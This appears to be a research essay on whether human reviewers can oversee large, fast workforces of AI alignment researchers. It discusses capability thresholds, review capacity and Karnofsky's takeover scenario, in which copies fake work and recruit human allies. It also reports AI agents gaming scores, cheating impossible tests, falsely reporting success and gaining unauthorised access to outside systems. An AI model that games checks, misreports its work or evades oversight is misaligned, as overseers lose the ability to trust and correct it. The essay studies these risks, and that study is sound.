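Whether the multiplier is 1.7 or 2.1 matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, uses a doubling of progress as a threshold. Until 2026 the policy had two separate thresholds for AI research. In its record of changes, Anthropic (2026) describes them as the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research and the ability to cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of "effective scaling", which combines growth in compute with improvements in how well developers use it. The first depends on what a single instance can do, and the second on what all the copies and the people working with them achieve together.

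Version 3.0, in February 2026, described the threshold as compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers, and version 3.1, in April, specified that it meant capabilities. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling researchers' productivity multiplies progress by only about 1.3, while doubling progress takes about 5.3 times the productivity. Versions 3.2 and 3.3, released by the end of May, list no changes to this threshold.

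According to the April system card, a model also meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. That is a much higher bar than entry-level work. The cost condition also makes speed and the number of copies relevant, since a brilliant researcher that is too expensive to run in many copies would not replace the staff.

Mythos Preview passed nearly all of Anthropic's older automated research tasks, some equivalent to 40 hours of an expert's work, so those tests can no longer show whether a model is near this bar. Anthropic relied instead on its staff's experience. Of 18 people it asked, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. The model's reported weaknesses included managing a week of ambiguous work,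 research taste and checking its own results. The Responsible Scaling Officer made the final judgement, and Anthropic admitted that the basis for it was hard to show outsiders.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR disagrees with part of the later assessment. It accepts that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A few days later, Anthropic released the system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and again decided that the threshold did not apply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected, citing METR's estimate of 1.9. Anthropic has a case under the policy's wording, because the threshold counts only the acceleration that comes from AI. But METR's interval reaches 2.8, and if AI accounted for 80% of the extra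 1.8, the multiplier from AI alone would be 2.4.

OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement use the same two kinds of measure. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches the "Critical" level if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company make a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, for several months. OpenAI intends the first Critical criterion as an early warning, which the fivefold speedup would later confirm. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of speed, which a company could reach long before a fivefold speedup, though OpenAI may also declare the Critical level based only on a model that amounts to a superhuman scientist.

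The forecast *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, defines a "superhuman coder" by its quality, speed and number of copies. It must do any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as its company's best engineer, and the company must be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers. A model that codes better than any human but needs too much compute to run that many copies would not qualify.

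With 30 times the speed and 30 times the number, the superhuman coder supplies 900 times the coding labour, yet the forecast gives it a progress multiplier of only about 5. With λ at 0.75, duplicated work reduces 900 to 384. If coding is half of a researcher's job, Kwa's formula converts 384 into an uplift of about 20, and Greenblatt's exponent reduces that to about 5. The close match is partly luck, since λ was only an illustration, but the calculation shows how 900 times the labour can produce only a fivefold speedup.

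Later stages in the forecast depend more on quality. A "superhuman AI researcher" can do the whole job of the best human researcher, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies, and has a multiplier of about 25. A "superintelligent AI researcher", vastly better than the best human, has a multiplier of about 250. In the accompanying story, the AI company has 300,000 copies of its AI in September 2027. They think 50 times as fast as people, and each would be better at AI research than any human even at human speed. The company's algorithms improve only about 50 times as fast as they would without AI, because it lacks the chips to run more experiments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets METR's findings as several months ahead of the forecast's schedule.

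Each of the 1,000 instances has a good researcher's judgement, so the model passes Anthropic's old entry-level test, and a company would reach OpenAI's High level if it gave its researchers enough copies. The model is not a superhuman coder as *AI 2027* defines the term, because its pace is 20 and the definition requires 30.

Whether a model meets Anthropic's test of doubled progress depends on how many copies run and how well labour replaces compute, as well as on the model's ability. Suppose a company with 2,000 researchers runs the 1,000 instances, again with the same chips. By Greenblatt's formula, with λ at 0.75, its progress multiplier would be about 2.9, well past the threshold of 2. If labour replaces compute only poorly, the multiplier would be about 1.7, short of the threshold. With ten instances, the company would fall short on either formula, though each copy would be just as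 capable.

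## Can people check the work of a fast and numerous AI workforce?

Faster alignment research makes the next model safer only if somebody can tell the sound results from the flawed ones. In the safety argument for the bootstrapping plans, people can do this because the AI works at their level. But reviewers need time to check the results as well as the ability to understand them.

Suppose the company that runs the 1,000 instances has 50 alignment researchers who do nothing but review. Judging research usually takes less time than doing it, so let each reviewer get through work ten times as fast as a human researcher would produce it. In a week, the 50 reviewers cover

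50 × 10 = 500 researcher-weeks

of the 20,000 that the instances produce, or 2.5%. To cover everything, they would have to check work 400 times as fast as a person produces it, which leaves them six minutes for each researcher-week. At the original checking speed, the company would need 2,000 reviewers.

Doubling either the speed or the number of copies halves the share of their work that reviewers can check. Extra copies give reviewers more separate results to read, while extra speed lets each copy build further on a result that nobody has checked. While waiting two days for a review, a copy working at 20 times human pace does nearly six more researcher-weeks of work, and a mistake in the first result may spoil all of it.

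Leike conceded to Filan in 2023 that nobody could look at all the work of millions of virtual researchers, and that reviewers would "miss lots of important bugs". If each reviewer could check the work of ten researchers, fifty reviewers would see 0.05% of the work of a million. *Alignment is not solved*, which Leike wrote later, claims that people will understand what a human-level researcher does, but this doesn't give reviewers time to read all the work. Anthropic did not yet have a human-level AI researcher, but the same post reports that Claude was already doing most of the work of reading transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did.

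Leike expects trouble once models become too capable for people to understand. Alignment work would then feel like raising a score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust". A team that has time to check only 2.5% of the work is in much the same position, even if it could understand every page.

### How much do people need to read?

Nobody rereads all of a human colleague's failed experiments, so checking everything AI researchers do may be too strict a standard. In Anthropic's August experiment, the agents tried 1,601 methods against ten alignment failures. A reviewer who studied only the best method for each failure would have had ten to check.

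A winning score is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts came before it, and Epoch AI found that agents may play down their reruns. A written record of every method would let a reviewer count the attempts, see what changed between them and test the winner again on fresh data. The agents in the August experiment posted their code and results to a shared forum, which gave people a similar record with almost no extra work. The record is more reliable if software writes it automatically, because an agent that writes its own can leave things out.

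The reviewers could also check a random sample. Suppose the week's work consists of 20,000 pieces of one researcher-week each, and k of them contain a serious flaw. The chance that a sample of 500 includes at least one flawed piece is about

1 − 0.975ᵏ.

Reviewers won't notice every flaw they look at, so the table also shows what happens if they spot one in five, or none.

| Flawed pieces among 20,000 | Reviewers spot every flaw they see | They spot one in five | They never spot this kind |
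|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0 |
| 10 | 22% | 5% | 0 |
| 100 | 92% | 39% | 0 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 99% | 0 |

Checking a sample of the work is a good way to find bad habits, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Once the company finds a bad habit, it can look for it everywhere and train it out of every copy. But a sample is likely to miss a single wrong step on which a whole safety argument depends. And if people can't recognize a certain kind of mistake, checking a bigger sample doesn't help them find it.

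### Confident and wrong, without any deceit

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute, is mainly about errors that nobody notices. The paper sets aside two familiar ways that automating alignment research could fail, which are sabotage by the AI researchers and an obvious failure to find a solution. In the failure it describes, no AI tries to mislead anyone. The research looks convincing but contains unnoticed errors, and the developers release a misaligned model believing they have succeeded.

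In their account, the end product of an automated alignment programme is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model, Agent N+1, is not scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The estimate has to be calibrated as well as reassuring. If developers give many models a 1% chance of scheming, about one in a hundred should turn out to be schemers. Each generation helps to assess the next, so one overconfident estimate can put an untrustworthy model to work on its successor.

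Bowkis and colleagues separate crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones that have no clear standard of success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For instance, people agree on whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they can't write down the rule. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those that people systematically misjudge. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

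Physics recovered because physicists could keep testing their ideas. The decisive test of an alignment method would be to put a powerful model where it could do serious harm and watch what it does, but a failed test might be a catastrophe. Researchers therefore use indirect measures, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. Someone has to judge how much each measure reveals about how a powerful model would behave when it could do serious harm, and someone has to combine all the evidence into one number.

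Combining evidence is hard even for experts who see the same facts. When METR studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, it found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain about how to combine it. A model's motives are surely harder to measure than the pace of research.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers by Agent N, each of which offers evidence that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. Some made-up numbers show what can go wrong. Suppose the developers start with even odds, and each paper halves the odds that the model is scheming. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the papers are worthless if it is. The probability of scheming is then

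0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%,

which is about 50 times as high. Another thousand papers that rely on the same theory would still leave it at 5%, just as extra votes from like-minded copies soon stop adding anything. Every paper may be correct in its own terms, so a reviewer who had time to read all ten might find nothing wrong with any of them.

Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and his co-authors give five reasons why an AI's errors would be harder to find:

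- Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- AI agents make mistakes that no person would think to look for. One might call a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the test is about.
- Copies share weights and training data, so their errors are more alike.
- The body of evidence is larger and has more hidden connections, and reviewers are under pressure to hurry.
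- A solution may depend on arguments that people can't follow.

Only the fourth of these is directly about the amount of work. A single slow instance trained on human approval would also learn to make mistakes that people miss. Hiring 2,000 reviewers would fix the shortage of time, but many of those mistakes would still get through.

The argument is theoretical, and it doesn't establish how much worse an AI's research would be than that of people, who also share assumptions and fashions. Today's agents often fail in obvious ways. In the open-ended research study by Kirgis and colleagues, the human graders easily rejected the agents' two papers. Bowkis and colleagues agree that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, but they expect this to change as tasks get harder to verify. They point to signs that models behave worse on harder tasks. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7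 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* made a similar objection, arguing that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, and that a field staffed by copies of one model would lose that. The commenter added that judgement isn't a separate step that someone could audit. An agent writing a new codebase makes dozens of small decisions, such as what to plot and which patterns to flag, and any of them could introduce an error.

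Leike agreed that correlated errors are a concern. He expected people to keep evaluating the important results for a while, which would let them notice shared errors and change the agents' instructions to avoid them. He also thought that most of the small judgement calls don't matter much. If he is right, 50 reviewers may be plenty, provided they know which results are important.

Choosing those results also takes judgement. If an agent picks the key papers for people to read, Bowkis and colleagues note, the developers have to trust the agent's choice instead. They suggest a way to test such a digest. One agent would periodically write a few new papers summarising the findings of all the research. A second agent, given only those papers, would try to predict the conclusions of the rest, and the better its predictions, the better the digest. People would then have only a small amount to check.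 This is only an idea for future research so far, and a second agent with the same blind spots as the first might accurately predict the other papers' conclusions even when they are wrong.

### Can harmless parts make a dangerous whole?

Besides making honest mistakes, a large AI workforce could do dangerous things that no single instance could. A developer therefore cannot show that the workforce is harmless just by showing that each instance is.

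Karnofsky's post on Cold Takes, the source of the estimate of 300 million copies, is the best-known argument from numbers to danger. He grants that AIs might have no "cognitive superpowers" and reasons as follows:

1. Each copy has skills like those of a highly paid professional, such as a scientist or a software engineer.
2. Whoever trains the system can run hundreds of millions of copies.
3. The copies can earn money to rent more hardware and can find ways to run more copies on the same hardware, so the population could reach billions.
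4. A population about as large as humanity, with similar skills and the aim of taking power from people, would be a threat to civilisation.

He compares the copies to a vast number of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He answers the objection that people could switch off the servers by saying that the AIs might recruit human allies, rent property through them, or make every copy appear to be hard at work for the company. Faking work in this way would be much easier if people never read most of the workforce's output.

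The conclusion depends on Karnofsky's explicit assumption that the AIs coordinate against people. He leaves the question of why they would do so to later posts. The conclusion also depends on his numbers, and a workforce equal to 20,000 people is too small for his argument to apply directly.

*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky by a self-described non-specialist, finds his conclusion plausible but doubts that the huge number of copies is critical to it. The author also wonders whether people would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers arriving within about a year. If a takeover needs far fewer copies than Karnofsky imagined, keeping the workforce small offers less protection.

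In a 2023 online discussion of OpenAI's plan, one commenter argued that the plan is attractive only because of scale, since anyone who wants a single human-level researcher at human speed can hire a person. One such AI might be safe to run without a deep understanding of how it works. With thousands of fast ones, the developer has to explain why the whole system is aligned. Knowing that no part of it wants to do harm, or would succeed if it tried, isn't enough. The commenter gave the example of a system that finds an important software vulnerability once every couple of months. Thousands of faster copies could find thousands of vulnerabilities and break into almost anything.

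The other side replied that more copies do more work, but not qualitatively better work. OpenAI made GPT-4 by training a new model rather than combining copies of GPT-3, and GPT-4 is more dangerous than ten copies of GPT-3. On this view, worrying new abilities come from inside a model, so using several weak AIs for a task is probably safer than using one strong one. One person also asked why many human-level minds would start to cooperate.

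On depth of thought, the experiments with teams of agents mostly support the reply, because copies of a model share its blind spots. But the copies don't need to think any better to find more vulnerabilities. Extra copies help most on tasks like this, where they can search different programs separately and it is easy to tell whether an attack works. If a person finds one vulnerability every two months, the 1,000 instances would find about 2,300 a week, assuming no two found the same one. The commenter also claimed that a group could come to pursue goals that none of its members has, but didn't explain how.

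The number of instances also matters when they don't cooperate. Suppose an instance does something seriously harmful once in every 10,000 researcher-weeks. One instance working at human speed would do so about once every 190 years, while the 1,000 instances would do so twice a week.

Tests on a single copy can easily miss a rate that low. If a developer runs 1,000 tests, each a researcher-week long, and sees no harmful act, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%, which would still allow 60 harmful acts a week across the workforce. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one act a week, the developer would need about 60,000 clean tests, which would take the whole workforce three weeks. The tests would also have to resemble the real work closely enough for the rates to match.

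### Low risk because of low ability

Companies already argue that the AI systems they use are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its case against dangerous misalignment by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing.

In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low. The reviewers attributed this mainly to what the models could not yet do, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied entirely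 on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing.

A finding that a model is low-risk because its abilities are limited gets weaker with each better model, and the bootstrapping plans need each instance to be as good as a good researcher. The plans could still work if models become useful before they become dangerous. Carlsmith expects an AI that could make people lose control to also be capable of top-level alignment research, so he thinks somebody would probably have had a capable enough AI researcher for at least a while beforehand. If numbers can partly replace ability, as Karnofsky believes, a company that runs many copies could reach the dangerous point sooner, which would shorten the period in which its models are useful and still safe.

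Among other limitations of its argument, Anthropic acknowledges that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that the relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

### Letting AI do the reading

If people don't have time to read everything, AI systems can do most of the reading. An AI reviewer that checks work ten times as fast as a person produces it could review all 20,000 researcher-weeks with a tenth of the workforce's labour.

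Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger check. A misconfiguration had connected Claude models to the internet during cybersecurity tests, and they had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts quickly and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and one contained a fourth incident.

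Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. At one minute per transcript, a person would need about 77 working years to read the flagged ones alone.

People could not have done the second search. The first search failed because it looked in too few places, and the failure was discovered only because an outside evaluator needed the data. Both searches also had a well-defined target, because internet access leaves addresses in the transcript, but a bad inference from a safety experiment can look exactly like a good one.

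People could also use AI reviewers to choose which pieces to read. Suppose 200 of the 20,000 pieces have a serious flaw, and an AI reviewer flags 500 pieces, including 160 of the flawed ones. If the 50 people read the flagged pieces, they would see 160 flawed ones, compared with about five in a random sample of 500.

The other 40 get through, and they may well be the ones that matter most. If the reviewer is another copy of the model that did the research, it will tend to miss the mistakes that the model misses in its own work. A reviewer from a different company is only somewhat better, since Kohli found that models from different companies were sometimes unanimously wrong. To find out what the AI reviewer misses, people would have to check some of the work it passed. If they spent a fifth of their time on this, they would come across one of the 40 about one week in five.

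Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment. The review is a sensible extra check, but it isn't independent, because the assessment is about Claude models.

Bowkis and colleagues also consider ways for AI to help people judge better. Agents could point reviewers to the important decisions in a piece of research. In a debate, two agents argue about a claim until a person has to settle only one decisive point. But existing methods of this kind assume that the small judgements are reliable and easy to combine. In a safety assessment, each small judgement is a probability, and nobody has worked out how the probabilities depend on one another. Even if people checked every part well, the calculation about the ten papers would be just as hard.

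### Research that a program can score

Leike's other answer is to make progress measurable, so that a program can check the research as fast as it arrives. *Alignment is not solved* gives the performance gap recovered and automated audits as examples. For other problems, researchers could write a list of marking criteria, let the agents optimise against it and refine it until it is hard to game.

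Both of Anthropic's experiments with automated alignment researchers worked this way, and in both, people caught agents gaming the score. A score also covers only what somebody thought to measure. Calculating performance gap recovered requires correct labels, which won't exist for questions that people can't answer. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents will eventually design the measures too, and a hidden flaw in one would then affect all the research that uses it.

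Leike reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although his team spent a good part of 2025 on them. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team has answers don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques have nothing to improve.

He points out that people could keep making the decisions that depend on research taste, because these take up only a very small part of a researcher's time. But by Amdahl's law, that small part limits the speedup. If taste takes 2% of the time now, and automation makes everything else instant, people get 50 times as much research done and spend all their time on taste. That would be an enormous gain, but the workforce in the example can do the work of 400 people for each of the 50 reviewers.

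### Research at a human level

Carlsmith's alignment MVP has to be only as good as the top human experts, and he considers research at that level "substantially easier" to judge than the work of a superintelligence that wants to deceive people. He thinks critics of automated research often mistakenly focus on the harder case, which he compares to asking a large team of untrained online workers to evaluate new research in string theory. Splitting the question into parts and listening to AIs debate it might not help the workers much, and string theorists might be in the same position if the research came from a superhuman AI.

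He also notes that anyone who believes people could solve alignment by themselves must believe that people can recognise a solution when a person produces it. But when an AI does the research, people may lack the usual evidence that the author was honestly trying.

He is less hopeful about judging conceptual work than about judging research that experiments can settle. He accepts that a safety case for an alignment MVP is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine varied evidence into an accurate estimate of risk.

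That is the same step that Bowkis and colleagues consider most dangerous, so the two sides agree more than they seem to. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people could do most of the conceptual work needed for the first automated researchers without much help from AI. Bowkis and colleagues fear that people's judgement on such questions is systematically flawed. If so, it doesn't help much that the research is at a human level.

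Carlsmith distinguishes between checking a piece of research and checking the process that produced it, for instance by studying how the model behaves across many situations or by examining its internal workings. Having many copies helps with the second kind of check. A company that hires 1,000 people has to learn whether it can trust each of them, but 1,000 copies of a model share one set of weights, so a careful study of the model applies to all of them, however many there are.

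The study has to use the model's behaviour on work that people can check well to predict its behaviour on work that they can't. Instances also become less alike as they work, because each builds up its own memory of a problem. Anthropic treats misalignment that appears only in particular contexts as a separate threat from misalignment that is present everywhere, and says the context-specific kind may be harder to find than the company expects.

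### Running fewer copies

A company can also run a smaller workforce, which takes no new training. The most labour that reviewers can keep up with is

(number of reviewers × checking speed) ÷ share of the work they want to check.

If the 50 reviewers check everything, they can keep up with at most 500 researcher-weeks of AI work a week, which is the output of 25 instances working at 20 times human pace. If they check only 10%, the limit rises to 5,000 researcher-weeks, or 250 instances.

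The stricter cap means giving up 97.5% of the labour. It allows about ten years of work a week, whereas Leike had hoped for thousands. Checking even one thousand years of work a week would take 5,200 reviewers.

Research would fall by less than labour, because labour has diminishing returns. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 and a λ of 0.75, cutting the workforce from 1,000 instances to 25 slows research by a factor of about 4.6. Running all 1,000 at a fortieth of their speed slows it by about 7.6, so a company that wants to limit the amount of work should cut copies before speed. With 25 instances, two reviewers could follow each one's work from start to finish. The slowdown figures are rough, because a 40-fold cut is outside the range for which Greenblatt offers his formula.

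Leike gave a reason to accept such losses in his interview with Filan. He was discussing the alignment tax, the capability a model loses when training makes it safer. A less capable chatbot may lose customers to its rivals, but an automated alignment researcher only has to be useful to its developer, whose real alternative is to hire more people.

A cap on the alignment workforce is much less attractive if the developer's other teams, or its competitors, run the same model without a cap, because alignment research would slow down relative to the AI progress it has to keep up with. Leike warned in *Alignment is not solved* that automation might make AI capabilities improve much faster and leave little time to work out how to align a superintelligence. A cap therefore makes most sense if it covers capabilities research too.

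AI companies have begun to discuss shared limits, but on a different quantity. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that OpenAI's Pachocki proposed in November that each lab adopt "common limits" and not cross one until it reaches a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. The limits would use other measurements along with pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A lower loss generally means a stronger model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures in reply and wrote that AI must not improve itself recursively without human oversight.

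Pretraining loss is a property of the model, so it stays the same however many copies a company runs and however fast they run. It also doesn't reflect what models learn from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which they learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could comply with a limit on loss and still multiply its AI labour a hundredfold.

Pachocki's proposal leaves room for other measurements. One could be the number of researcher-weeks of work that a company's agents produce for each one its reviewers can check. The company could calculate this from its own records. Outsiders would need those records too, but Anthropic's redactions in METR's November assessment suggest that a company might not publish them.
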